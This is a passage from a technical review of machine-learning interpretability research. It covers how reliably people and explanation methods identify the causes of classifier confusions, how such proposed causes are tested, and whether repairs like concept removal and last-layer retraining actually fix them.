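To check what the features represent, the researchers computed which output words each top feature makes more likely. These words included "flight" and "gravity" for outer space, and "occupied" and "vacated" for the gap between teeth. The result is encouraging but covers only a few words. They acknowledge that the strongest feature may have nothing to do with the word's meaning, so a weaker feature could still separate the senses.

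Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, examined all the features that a word activates. They selected 407 SemCor words with two clearly different senses and called a feature sense-blind if both senses activated it at a similar strength. In autoencoders for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, 18% to 36% of the active features were sense-blind, depending on the layer. For GPT-2, a dictionary four times as large gave nearly the same result.

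They conclude that these features represent a word's written form instead of its meaning. Their main evidence comes from the neurons of nine language models. In all nine, activation patterns were more similar for the same word used with two different meanings than for two different words with the same meaning.

But a feature can also be sense-blind because it responds to something unrelated to the word or its meaning. One feature in Ait Hou and Hwa's study was sense-blind for 232 words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and was active on 47.5% of all inputs. They say it encodes word form, but a feature that responds to so many words can't identify any of them. Its automatically generated label, "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale", doesn't fit either.

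They also tested whether the model uses the neurons that distinguish senses. For 53 words, they replaced the activations of selected neurons in GPT-2 with their average values and measured how much the model's perplexity changed. Perplexity is higher when the model predicts a text less well.

| Neurons replaced | Change for texts with sense A | Change for texts with sense B |
|---|---|---|
| Selective for sense A | +0.55 | −0.10 |
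| Selective for sense B | +0.10 | +2.62 |
| Sense-blind | −0.07 | +0.17 |
| Random | −0.64 | −0.32 |

Replacing the neurons for sense B mainly harmed predictions for sense B, as you would expect if the model uses them to represent that sense. The result for sense A is less convincing, because replacing random neurons changed the perplexity more, though in the other direction. In a separate measurement, GPT-2 predicted words that fit the correct sense 73% of the time. Replacing sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, and replacing sense-blind ones lowered it by less than 1.

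## How often are the reasons that people give correct?

In the study that checked people's answers most directly, about half were right. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, showed people groups of photographs that a network often failed on and asked what kind of photograph gave it trouble. They then tested the answers on other photographs, and 70 of the 136 they could test were correct.

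In these failures, the network had to list the objects in a photograph and missed one, such as a giraffe. No one checked what it had mistaken the giraffe for, so the results apply to confusions between classes only by analogy. In both cases, though, the person has a similar task, which is to look at some failures and say what they have in common.

### Testing 180 hypotheses

Johnson and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small image network, on photographs from MS-COCO. They chose five kinds of object: aeroplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli. For each kind, Domino and PlaneSpot, two of the automatic methods described earlier, each produced four groups of photographs on which the network often failed. As a baseline, they also drew four random groups per kind from the photographs in which the network had missed the object. This gave 40 groups from the two methods and 20 from the baseline.

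The 15 participants were computer science students with some knowledge of machine learning. They first saw a random sample of 40 photographs of an object, then 20 photographs from one group, with the failures marked in red. They had to write one description that fitted as many of the 20 as possible. Each participant described 12 groups, and three participants described each group, which makes 180 hypotheses.

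A hypothesis such as "the network misses giraffes when people are feeding them" makes a claim about all such photographs, including those the participant never saw. Johnson and colleagues tested it with the performance gap:

gap = accuracy on all photographs of the object − accuracy on those that fit the description

They counted a hypothesis as correct if the gap was above 0.2. Suppose the network finds 85% of all giraffes but only 60% of those that people are feeding. The gap is 0.25, so the hypothesis counts as correct. If the network found 70% of them, the gap would be 0.15 and the hypothesis would count as wrong, even though the network would miss these giraffes twice as often as giraffes in general. *GH-ESD* objects to fixed thresholds because error rates vary so much between groups. Their choice of threshold mattered little for comparing the methods, since Domino did significantly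 better than the baseline at every threshold from 0.1 to 0.4.

Finding every photograph that fits a description would take too long, so the researchers had CLIP rank the photographs by similarity to the description, then looked through the 80 closest and kept up to 40 that fitted. They did this without knowing which method had produced the group or how often the network had failed on the photographs. They left out 44 hypotheses for which they found fewer than 15 photographs.

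They also needed an accuracy for the object in general, and the result depends heavily on which photographs are used to measure it. CLIP seems to rank clear, unobstructed views higher. The network found the broccoli in 88% of the 100 photographs that CLIP placed closest to "a photo of broccoli", but in only 58% of all broccoli photographs. Suppose it finds 60% of the broccoli on pizzas. The hypothesis "broccoli on pizza" is then correct if the comparison is with CLIP's 100 photographs (a gap of 0.28), but wrong if it is with all of them (a gap of −0.02).

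In the main analysis, Johnson and colleagues used the 100 photographs that CLIP selected, because CLIP had also selected the photographs that fit the description and probably favoured clear views there too. They then repeated the check in two other ways.

| How they checked the hypotheses | Random failures | PlaneSpot | Domino | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary CLIP search, compared with CLIP's 100 photographs of the object | 35% | 49% | 73% | 51% |
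| Ordinary CLIP search, compared with all photographs of the object | 20% | 41% | 53% | 37% |
| Search for photographs that fit the description better than the object's name, compared with all photographs | 48% | 67% | 89% | 68% |

The share of correct hypotheses is between 37% and 68%, depending on the check, but the order of the three columns is the same for every check. The standard errors in the first row give 95% intervals of about 22–48% for random failures, 33–64% for PlaneSpot and 59–86% for Domino. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because each participant wrote 12 of the hypotheses and three people described the same group. In the main analysis, only the difference between Domino and the baseline was statistically significant.

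A correct hypothesis in this study describes when the network fails but doesn't explain why. For example, if the network misses giraffes that people are feeding, the cause could be the people, the bent neck or the short distance to the camera. Fewer than half of the participants may therefore have been able to name the cause.

To measure a confusion, one could replace accuracy with the share of images given a particular wrong label. The gap for "red leaves" would be the share of red-leaved oaks labelled maple minus the share of all oaks labelled maple.

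### Ignoring the successes

Participants found the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot easier to describe than random failures. Their descriptions of these groups also fitted more of the photographs, about 13 of the 20, compared with 9 for random failures. People who evaluated such methods earlier often assumed that a description deserves more trust if it fits nearly the whole group.

Johnson and colleagues found almost no correlation (0.06) between the number of photographs a hypothesis fitted and whether it was correct. Among hypotheses that fitted at least 15 of the 20 photographs, 60% were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about groups from the two methods. With about 85 hypotheses, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from roughly −0.16 to 0.27, so a weak link is possible but a strong one is unlikely.

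One reason is that a property can be common among the failures simply because it is common everywhere. Take 100 invented photographs of huskies, 20 of which a network labels as wolves:

| | Snow | No snow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled wolf | 16 | 4 | 20 |
| Labelled husky | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Total | 80 | 20 | 100 |

The network mislabels 20% of the huskies whether or not they are in snow. But someone who looks only at the 20 mistakes will see snow in 16 of them and may well conclude that snow makes the network answer "wolf". Studying the mistakes more carefully can't prevent this base-rate error, because it comes from ignoring the correctly labelled huskies, 80% of which are also in snow.

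Automatic methods can make the error more tempting. A method that looks for groups with many errors may pick an unrepresentative part of a larger group, even though the network does no worse than usual on the larger group as a whole, as in the earlier example of zebras with people. Johnson and colleagues suspect that this is why a good fit was such weak evidence of correctness in their study.

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) repeats this warning, citing Johnson and colleagues. It introduces SemSlicer, a tool that tries to collect every input that fits a given description. Several participants in the 2023 study had wanted something similar. One wrote that it would have helped to retrieve other images to "see how good my label (hypothesis) was". Most existing tools retrieve the photographs most similar to the supporting examples, so Johnson and colleagues suggest that tools should also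 look for photographs that contradict a hypothesis.

### Different people give different reasons

Three participants described each of the 40 groups from Domino and PlaneSpot. Their descriptions all meant the same thing for only 25% of the groups, and all three differed for 30%.

The real agreement may be even lower, because Johnson and colleagues counted two descriptions as the same if either of two annotators judged that they meant the same thing. Of the 48 pairs counted as the same, 22 were matched by only one annotator. *HiBug2* (2025) cites this kind of disagreement when it discusses why methods for finding groups of errors are hard to evaluate.

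Two different descriptions of a group of photographs can both be correct, because a photograph has many properties. The giraffes in a group might be both far away and partly behind trees, and the network might do badly on distant giraffes and also on partly hidden ones. But if three people each name a different property and only one of those properties affects the network, two of the people are wrong. A person working alone wouldn't notice the problem.

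Some disagreement about the reason is unavoidable when there are few examples. *Towards Better Generalization and Interpretability in Unsupervised Concept-Based Models* (2025) includes a quiz question, from a study with 72 people, about which of five images doesn't belong with the others. The answer is the third image, but people could all choose it and still disagree about why, because it shows the only bird and also the only animal with a black coat.

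Small groups also share properties by chance. Suppose a person could notice any of 50 properties, each present in half of all photographs of a class and independent of the others. In five photographs picked at random, there is about an 80% chance that at least one property is present in all five. With 20 photographs, the chance that at least one is present in 15 or more is still about 65%. Someone who looks long enough will therefore often find a good description of a random group.

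People may also choose the property that is easiest to name. If a group of husky photographs shows snow and also has an unusual mix of contrast and camera angle, most people would probably say "snow". None of these studies measured how often this happens, but Johnson and colleagues made it more likely by asking for a single clear concept. Their instructions gave "small tennis rackets" as an example of a bad description, because people may disagree about what counts as small. These rules made the hypotheses easier to test, but a network may well fail gradually as objects get smaller.

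The instructions also ruled out descriptions that combine two groups. In a pilot study without this rule, participants often wrote combinations such as "silhouetted giraffe OR giraffe with striped animal". If a group contains two kinds of failure, a participant who follows the rule can describe only one of them.

### The interpretability illusion

People also try to work out what a neuron represents by collecting the inputs that activate it most strongly and naming it after their common theme. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* that this theme can depend on which dataset the inputs come from. A neuron in BERT can seem to represent a single, simple concept in sentences from one dataset, although it encodes something far more complex and sentences from other datasets would suggest something else.

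Bolukbasi and colleagues found the same effect for directions in the embedding space, which combine several neurons. A clear theme in one set of examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron or direction has only that meaning.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the first entry of an embedding is high for sentences about music and the second is high for sentences about law. The direction (1, 1) then responds equally to both. In a collection of concert reviews, the highest-scoring sentences will be about music, and in a collection of court reports they will be about law. A person who reads only the reviews will call it the music direction, which is accurate for those reviews but misses the network's equal response to law along that direction.

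Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's embedding space and partly to the datasets, each of which covers only a narrow range of possible English sentences. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations* (2023), Ramaswamy and others found a similar dependence on the examples used with images.

Using more varied examples should reduce the risk. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may avoid the illusion because it studied neurons that each promote one specific next word, and tested them on The Pile, a large collection of different kinds of text. It adds that the illusion could still occur if a neuron's strongest responses all came from one kind of text.

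### Guessing the network's wrong answer

Shen and Huang (2020), in *How Useful Are the Machine-Generated Interpretations to General Users?*, asked online workers to guess the wrong labels that a neural network had given to ImageNet photographs. The workers saw a photograph with its correct label, were told that a computer had labeled the photograph incorrectly, and picked the network's answer from five options. The other four options were random ImageNet labels. Some workers also saw five heatmaps, made with three attribution methods, that highlighted the parts of the photograph that mattered for the network's answer.

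The heatmaps made people worse at this task. In the first experiment, workers guessed correctly 73% of the time with heatmaps and 81% without. But the two conditions used different photographs, and most of the workers took part in both. The second experiment used the same 200 photographs in both conditions and separate groups of workers, and the difference was about as large. The researchers had sorted the mistakes by their apparent cause:

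| Apparent cause of the mistake | Photographs | Correct guesses without heatmaps | Correct guesses with heatmaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two classes look alike | 112 | 84% | 66% |
| The network relied on part of the object | 44 | 52% | 57% |
| The photograph shows several objects | 20 | 71% | 74% |
| The network relied on the background | 18 | 59% | 41% |
| The ImageNet label is wrong | 6 | 77% | 67% |
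| All | 200 | 73% | 63% |

The drops for similar classes and for backgrounds were statistically significant in both experiments. These are also two of the cases where people would most want a confusion explained. Shen and Huang suggest that the drops may have occurred because the heatmaps were inaccurate, especially for photographs that the network got wrong, or because people found them hard to read. They also suggest that showing all the heatmaps on one page could have made a good one less helpful.

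The workers scored highly without heatmaps by relying on what they expected to look similar, which doesn't require understanding the network. If a photograph shows a husky and the options are wolf, teapot, canoe, violin and lemon, anyone can guess "wolf" from the animal's appearance. The workers would probably have done much worse if the other four options had been breeds of dog. Expectations about what looks similar can also make a wrong reason seem obvious.

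If a network labels 90% of photographs correctly, a person can predict 90% of its answers by naming the object, without knowing anything about the network. To account for this, a study with 1,150 participants reported in *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) used equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers from the network in a task where prior knowledge could help. Participants saw explanations only during a short training phase, so that the explanations couldn't give away the answers in the test.

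### When the explanation is correct

People also make mistakes when the explanation is correct, so inaccurate heatmaps can't be the only problem. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 200 people who each had at least a bachelor's degree. The researchers used artificial curves so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each curve varied at random, but in one place the researchers had added either a peak (class A) or a valley (class B). They used no real network, so they knew the exact rule behind every answer, but they told participants that an AI had classified the curves.

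A coloured band on each curve marked the part that had supposedly determined the answer. For one group of participants, the band was in the right place apart from some added noise. For the others, the researchers shifted it so that only 85%, 70% or 55% of it covered the peak or valley. Participants practised on 20 curves, seeing the correct answer after each guess, and then predicted the answers for 20 more. Afterwards, they described the pattern they thought the AI had used.

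| Share of the band in the right place | Correct predictions | Named the right rule | Named a wrong rule | Named no rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 | 31 | 6 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 | 25 | 9 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 | 37 | 9 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 | 33 | 13 |

Guessing would give 50%. Even when given fully correct explanations, only 14 of 51 people named the right rule, and more than twice as many named a wrong one, such as the overall trend of the curve. Some of the wrong answers may be because an abstract pattern is hard to describe in a sentence or two. The task was also unfamiliar and took most people only about 12 minutes, so people may do better with photographs of things they know.

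A person who can predict a network's answers may still give the wrong reason for them. Of the 23 people who saw correct explanations and predicted at least 16 of the 20 test answers, 12 named the right rule, 9 named a wrong one and 2 named none. The other 11 may have learned to respond to the shape under the band without being able to say what it was.

People also judged their own understanding poorly. Of those given correct explanations, 59% agreed that they understood how the AI worked. So did 37% of those given the least accurate explanations, although that group predicted barely better than chance. People's ratings of their understanding were related to their performance only when the explanations were fully correct, and even then not strongly. Users can therefore be satisfied with explanations even when they have learned almost nothing from them, which is a problem for studies that measure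 only satisfaction.

### Exploring the space between the examples

People may find the correct reason more often by trying out changes than by looking at fixed examples. *From Embeddings to Exploration* (Vanbrabant, Thys and colleagues, 2026) presents LAPEX, a tool for doing this. It uses a variational autoencoder, a network that turns images into short vectors and can turn any such vector back into an image. The user can pick two places on a map, move a slider between them and watch a picture of a shirt gradually become a dress while the classifier labels each step. An ordinary t-SNE map can show only the images already in the data.

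Sixteen people with a background in computer science used both LAPEX and a t-SNE map, one on handwritten digits and the other on Fashion-MNIST. When asked to explain what would turn an image of one class into another, they scored an average of 63% with the t-SNE map and 90% with LAPEX. The difference was statistically significant, but the study was small, and the 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 4 to 52 percentage points.

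In another task, participants drew the boundary between two classes and explained why it was there. Their scores didn't differ significantly between the two tools, but the eight people who used the t-SNE map second were more confident in the answers they gave with it, apparently because its clusters looked more separated. t-SNE can exaggerate this separation, so their confidence may be unjustified.

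LAPEX also gave some participants a false impression. Participants ranked three areas of the map by how much they trusted the classifier there, and one of these areas contained no real images. After seeing generated images in the empty area, nine of the 16 ranked it higher than they had with the t-SNE map. Four of them placed it above an area where all the real images belonged to one class. The classifier labelled the generated images with high confidence, but there were no real images to check those labels against. The generated images also depend on what the autoencoder, a separate network, has learned to generate, as well as on the classifier.

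### What people are good at

The same studies also give reasons to keep people involved. A person can notice when the label is wrong and the network is right, but a method that counts every disagreement as an error can't. Shen and Huang sorted 1,000 of the network's mistakes by hand into five kinds, one of which was wrong ImageNet labels. These made up 17 of the 400 photographs in their two experiments, or about 4%. Shen and Huang judged the labels themselves, but anyone can check their judgement by looking at the photographs. It is much harder to check a claim about what the network responds to.

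People can also suggest properties that nobody has put on a list. For one of PlaneSpot's groups, all three participants independently wrote that the network had trouble with broccoli on pizza. Domino's phrases can come only from a list prepared in advance, and a list of common backgrounds and colours might well not include pizza. The participants' agreement does not prove that the network does worse on such photographs, but it gives the researchers something specific to test.

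Disagreement can be useful for the same reason. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a team could discuss several hypotheses about the same group. If three people each had an independent 50% chance of being right, at least one would be right 87.5% of the time. Real teams would do worse, because people who look at the same 20 photographs tend to make the same mistakes. They would also still have to find out which hypothesis was right.

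*Peel, Don't Whack* (2026) describes a program that proposes spurious cues and keeps those that pass a statistical test. On three datasets with known cues, 50% to 61% of the hypotheses it kept matched a known cue, or 61% to 67% under a more lenient rule for matching words. These figures are probably somewhat too low, since even the lenient rule rejected many reasonable descriptions of a background, such as "forested". The program's results are close to the 51% for people in the main analysis by Johnson and colleagues, but the tasks were too different to tell whether people or programs are right more often.

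## How can a proposed reason be tested, and does acting on it remove the confusion?

Suppose someone claims that a network mistakes oaks for maples because their leaves are red. There are five common ways to test such a claim, listed here roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What a good result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Check new data | The confusion is more common when the property is present | Whether the property causes it |
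| Edit the input | Changing the property changes the network's answer | Whether the edit changed something else too |
| Switch off an internal feature | The network uses that feature for these inputs | Whether the feature means what its name suggests |
| Plant a known cause | The explanation method can find causes of this kind | Whether it is right about this confusion |
| Repair the network | Acting on the reason reduces the confusion | Whether the repair worked for that reason |

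The order is only rough, because a careful edit can be better evidence than a repair without a proper comparison.

### New photographs and edited ones

New data can easily provide evidence against a proposed reason, as the performance gap did for about half of the hypotheses in the previous section. But a higher error rate on red-leaved oaks could still be caused by something that often accompanies red leaves, such as low autumn light.

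Editing a photograph can change the colour of the leaves without changing the lighting. When Fröhlich and colleagues reddened the leaves in photographs of five oaks, maple became more probable for all five. In a sign test, which assumes that colour has no effect and that each photograph is equally likely to move either way, the chance that all five move towards maple is (1/2)⁵ = 1/32, or about 3%. The chance that at least four do is 6/32, or 19%, so one exception among five photographs makes the evidence weak. With ten photographs, nine moving towards maple would be convincing (the chance of at least nine is about 1%) and eight would be borderline (5.5% for at least eight).

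The 1/32 is not the probability that the explanation is wrong, and it doesn't show that nearly all oaks would react the same way. If reddening the leaves raised maple's probability for only 55% of oaks, all five oaks tested would still show a rise about 5% of the time. The test also ignores the size of each change, and three of the five oaks kept their label.

The assumption that an edit is equally likely to raise or lower maple's probability may also be wrong, because almost any edit can make an oak look less typical, which lowers the score for oak and helps its closest rival. If 80% of arbitrary edits raised maple's probability, it would rise in all five photographs about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). The leaf edit therefore needs a control edit of equal size, such as recolouring the same number of bark pixels by the same amount with the same software. The numbers below are invented.

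| Rise in maple's probability (points) | Photo 1 | Photo 2 | Photo 3 | Photo 4 | Photo 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After reddening the leaves | 12 | 9 | 15 | 7 | 10 |
| After reddening the bark | 10 | 11 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

The leaf edit raised maple's probability in all five photographs, but it raised it more than the bark edit did in only three. If each edit were equally likely to have the larger effect, the leaf edit would come out ahead in at least three photographs 50% of the time, so these results are not evidence that the leaves in particular cause the confusion. Two edits that change the same number of pixels may also move the embedding by different distances, so whether they are of "equal size" depends on which is measured.

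### Switching off a feature

The aircraft experiments showed that an internal feature can be most active where the decisive evidence is and still hardly affect the answer. Switching the feature off tests whether it affects the answer, but the test needs a control, because removing any large set of features may harm a network.

In *FIND*, Lertvittayakumjorn, Specia and Toni (2020) ran a comparison of this kind on small text classifiers with 30 features each. For every feature, they drew a word cloud of the phrases that activated it most, and ten online workers judged which class the phrases suggested. A feature scored high if the workers' answers matched the class it supported in the network. The researchers then sorted the features by score into three sets of ten and disabled one or two sets at a time.

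In a classifier of restaurant reviews, disabling the ten features people rated best left performance far worse than disabling the ten they rated worst, which slightly improved the macro F1. In a classifier of product reviews, disabling the worst-rated features slightly reduced performance. The best-rated and worst-rated sets were the same size, so the number of disabled features can't explain the difference in their effects. The experiment supports people's judgement of whole sets of features, but it doesn't show that any single feature causes a particular confusion.

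### Planting a cause

For an ordinary confusion, nobody knows the right explanation in advance, so researchers can add a spurious cue to the training data and check whether an explanation method reveals it. In the test by Abid and colleagues, the method usually identified the planted cue, but the cue was already on the method's list of concepts. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether explanations help a user who doesn't suspect the cue.

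Researchers used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of ten dog breeds. They added a cue (a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. To confirm that a network had learned the cue, they added the cue to images the network had placed in other classes and counted how many moved to the cue's class. They called a network spurious if more than 85% moved, and normal if fewer than 10% moved for every cue and class. This is also an edit test, and networks that did not learn the cue are a useful control because the same edit has little effect on them.

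Adebayo and colleagues then compared heatmaps with an ideal map that highlights only the cue, on a similarity scale where 1 means identical. For hand X-rays with a tag, the heatmaps of spurious networks scored 0.65 to 0.81, depending on the attribution method. The heatmaps of normal networks, which hardly responded to the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so a highlighted tag is weak evidence that the network relies on it. None of the heatmap methods reliably revealed the blur.

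They also tested TCAV, which measures how strongly a class score depends on a concept direction supplied by the user. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but it had trouble detecting the blur. When they tested only ordinary concepts, such as the parts of the hand that doctors examine, the results for spurious and normal networks were too similar to reveal the problem.

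200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). About half of them had trained a machine learning model before. The researchers told one randomly chosen group about possible spurious cues, but not the other. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Normal network, not told | Spurious network, not told | Normal network, told | Spurious network, told |
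|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who knew about possible cues and also saw TCAV results gave the spurious network a median rating below the middle of the scale. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that none of the methods works for users who don't suspect the cue. That may be slightly too harsh, because heatmaps and TCAV lowered the uninformed group's median from 4 to 3, though a 3 is not a clear rejection. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposes another way to evaluate explanations when the cue is unknown and argues that some methods may detect such cues.

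The planted cues were also very strong, with a tag changing the network's answer more than 85% of the time. Such cues should be among the easier ones to find, so methods that miss them will probably miss weaker ones too. Even methods that find them may fail on a real confusion with several partial causes.

### Disabling the features that people reject

If a reason is right, acting on it should reduce the confusion. Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues tried this on a classifier that labels people as surgeons or nurses from short biographies. Such classifiers often mislabel female surgeons as nurses and male nurses as surgeons. Online workers again judged the word clouds, and the researchers disabled every feature whose class most workers disagreed with, then retrained the last layer.

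This removed about 11 of the 30 features on average. A measure of how unequally the network treats men and women fell from 0.250 to 0.163 for surgeons mistaken for nurses, and from 0.338 to 0.149 for nurses mistaken for surgeons. But the workers had kept features for phrases such as "she supervises nursing students", which mention both gender and occupation. When one annotator instead disabled every feature with prominent gender words, 12 on average, the inequality fell further. Because the two versions removed almost the same number of features, the further drop is fairly good evidence that the gender words contributed to the confusion. Macro F1 fell from 0.950 to 0.933.

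The same procedure failed on a classifier of abusive comments, which tended to label harmless comments about women as abusive. Disabling the 12 features that the workers rejected made this gender bias worse. Many of the remaining features responded to phrases that were both abusive and about women, and perhaps retraining gave these features more weight. Disabling every feature with gender words, 18 of the 30, reduced the bias on most measures but lowered macro F1 by 4% on the original data and 1% on a second data set. Someone who saw only the first result could have concluded that gender words were not the cause, although many of the relevant features were still active.

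A correct reason can also lead to a repair that lowers the test score. In a classifier that separates posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, many features for atheism detected the names of people who wrote or appeared in the posts. After the researchers disabled the features that workers rejected, macro F1 fell from 0.853 to 0.828 on posts from the same collection but rose from 0.731 to 0.799 on web pages from elsewhere. One would expect this if the names are useful only within the original collection.

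### Pulling two classes apart on a map

A repair can also work without any stated reason. Hinterreiter, Streit and Kainz (2020), in *Projective Latent Interventions for Understanding and Fine-tuning Classifiers*, let a user separate two confused classes by hand on a similarity map. They first train a small network to reproduce a t-SNE map from the classifier's outputs. The user then moves the clusters apart or makes them more compact, and the classifier trains further on the loss

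(1 − λ) · L_class + λ · L_map

where L_class penalises wrong labels and L_map penalises the distance between each image's position on the map and the place the user chose for it. The number λ sets how much the user's changes count.

On CIFAR-10, separating trucks from automobiles raised the F1 scores of these classes by about 5% compared with ordinary training of the same length, without reducing overall accuracy. The results for fetal ultrasound images were more mixed. The classifier had to recognise six standard views and confused three views of the heart. The researchers moved two of these, the right and left outflow tracts, and trained for seven more epochs with λ = 0.1.

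| View of the heart | Share found, ordinary training | Share found, after the map change | Precision, ordinary training | Precision, after the map change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right outflow tract | 0.38 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Left outflow tract | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Four chambers | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.85 |

(Precision is the share of the network's answers for a view that are correct.) The network found almost twice as many of the right outflow tracts, but it missed 72% of the left ones, up from 54%. The share of all heart pictures it labelled correctly rose from 0.76 to 0.81, and results for the other three views hardly changed. The outflow tract results are what one would expect if the boundary had mainly moved in favour of the right one. In some other runs, individual classes improved much more, often while others got much worse.

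The training set contained about three times as many pictures of the four-chamber view as of the left outflow tract, and twice as many as of the right. Giving the rarer views more weight might have had a similar effect, without a map. Hinterreiter and colleagues also found that accuracy didn't always change with the map. For handwritten digits, the clusters moved as intended but accuracy hardly changed, while the ultrasound classifier improved although its map changed little. The repair's success is therefore weak evidence that closeness on the map caused the confusion.

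### When removing the right cue isn't enough

Much of the recent work on repair uses Waterbirds, a set of photographs in which most waterbirds have water behind them and most landbirds have land. Networks tend to rely on the background, so they often mislabel waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Researchers report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the combination of bird and background that the network handles worst.

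*Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) describes what happened when its researchers removed the background concepts from a concept bottleneck model. Accuracy on landbirds over water rose by 0.397, but accuracy on waterbirds fell by 0.232 over land and by 0.532 over water. A small invented example shows how this can happen even if the background really is the cause. Let the margin of waterbird over landbird be

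2 × water + 0.5 × webbed feet − 1

where "water" and "webbed feet" are 1 if present and 0 if not.

| Photograph | Original margin | Without the water term | Without the water term, bias −0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 1.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Waterbird on land | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| Landbird on water | 1 | −1 | −0.25 |
| Landbird on land | −1 | −1 | −0.25 |

A positive margin means "waterbird". Removing the water term corrects the landbird on water, but the model then classifies every bird as a landbird, because its bias of −1 suited a model that also used the water term. Changing the bias to −0.25 makes all four answers correct. In the actual study, retraining on the bird concepts alone improved accuracy on the two hardest groups by 0.101 and 0.064, while retraining on the background concepts alone lowered accuracy by about 0.1 on each.

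Removing a concept can also be enough to improve accuracy. *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings* (2025) reports that removing background concepts from CLIP's embeddings raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 22.6%. CLIP labelled the pictures without any training on this task, so there may have been no bias that depended on the background. On photographs from wildlife cameras, the same approach raised accuracy from 6.23% to 18.8%, so most labels were still wrong.

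Ordinary retraining can bring the cue back. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, Enouen and Galhotra (2025) asked six people to remove concepts that seemed irrelevant to the birds. Of the two models in the study, PIP-Net represents concepts as image patches and Post-hoc CBM represents them as words. The table gives worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds.

| Repair | PIP-Net | Post-hoc CBM |
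|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9% | 25.8% |
| Remove the concepts | 74.4% | 13.9% |
| Remove them and retrain normally | 72.5% | 33.2% |
| Remove them and retrain with CBDebug | 79.4% | 51.9% |

In Post-hoc CBM, normal retraining replaced "forest" and "tree" with "bamboo", another background concept. CBDebug, the researchers' method, prevents this by giving more weight to training examples that go against the cue, such as waterbirds on land. Suppose the training set contains 45 waterbirds on water, 5 waterbirds on land, 45 landbirds on land and 5 landbirds on water. If background and species were unrelated, each group would have 25 birds. Each common example gets a weight of 25/45, or 0.56, and each rare one gets 25/5, or 5, so that every group counts equally. CBDebug also mixes pictures of the unwanted concepts into some training photographs.

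The results for Post-hoc CBM varied a lot, with a standard deviation of about 16 points for CBDebug. The method can also lower accuracy on other groups. In a test on recognising blond hair in celebrity photographs, where a language model chose the concepts to remove, worst-group accuracy rose from 8.7% to 51.3%, but average accuracy fell from 76.2% to 68.7%.

### A successful repair with the wrong explanation

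Last-layer retraining keeps the rest of the network and trains a new last layer on data the network hasn't seen. It often raises worst-group accuracy, and earlier work found a gain even when the new data seemed as unbalanced as the original training data. Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) investigated why in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*.

They first suspected that neural collapse explained the gain, but the evidence didn't support this. In neural collapse, the embeddings of all training images of a class gather around the class average, which for waterbirds would mostly reflect birds on water. Embeddings of new images don't collapse in this way, so a last layer trained on them might find a boundary with a wider margin that depends less on the background. But neural collapse didn't seem to occur within the usual training time on any of four data sets, and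 the new last layer approached the widest possible margin only extremely slowly.

The actual reason appears to be simply that the new data had a better balance of groups. Retraining the last layer on data with the same balance as the training data brought no improvement, while better balance raised worst-group accuracy sharply and worse balance lowered it. Some methods improve the balance without using group labels. For example, suppose a dataset has 1,000 waterbirds, 50 of them on land, and 3,000 landbirds. Reducing the landbirds to 1,000 to balance the two classes also doubles the share of the dataset made up of waterbirds on land, from 1.25% to 2.5%.

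The repair would have worked whichever explanation was right, so its success could not show which one was. Hill and colleagues could find out only by changing the balance separately and checking whether neural collapse happened at all. For the same reason, retraining with extra red-leaved oaks needs to be compared with retraining with extra ordinary oaks.

A repair can work through a different cue from the expected one. *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (2026) ranks the concepts in a trained network by how likely they are to be spurious, then suppresses the top ones without retraining. The largest gains in worst-group accuracy were 17.9 points for Waterbirds and 10.4 points for the celebrity photographs. The expected cue in the celebrity photographs was gender, because few of the blond people in the training data are men. But the suppressed concepts correlated only weakly with gender, so the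 improvement doesn't confirm that gender caused the confusion. The method can also suppress useful features that are mixed up with a spurious one.

Pasichnyk (2026), in *Critical Damping as a Momentum Schedule*, describes a repair that looked successful until he compared it with others of the same size. He attributed a CIFAR-10 network's common confusions to particular layers and gave a reason for each. For example, the network supposedly took deer for dogs because its first layer responded to brown texture. He chose the layers using gradients for the mislabelled images, which measure how strongly small changes to each layer would affect the errors. Retraining the three highest-ranked of seven groups of layers fixed 55 errors and created 49 new ones, a net gain of 6 out of 452.

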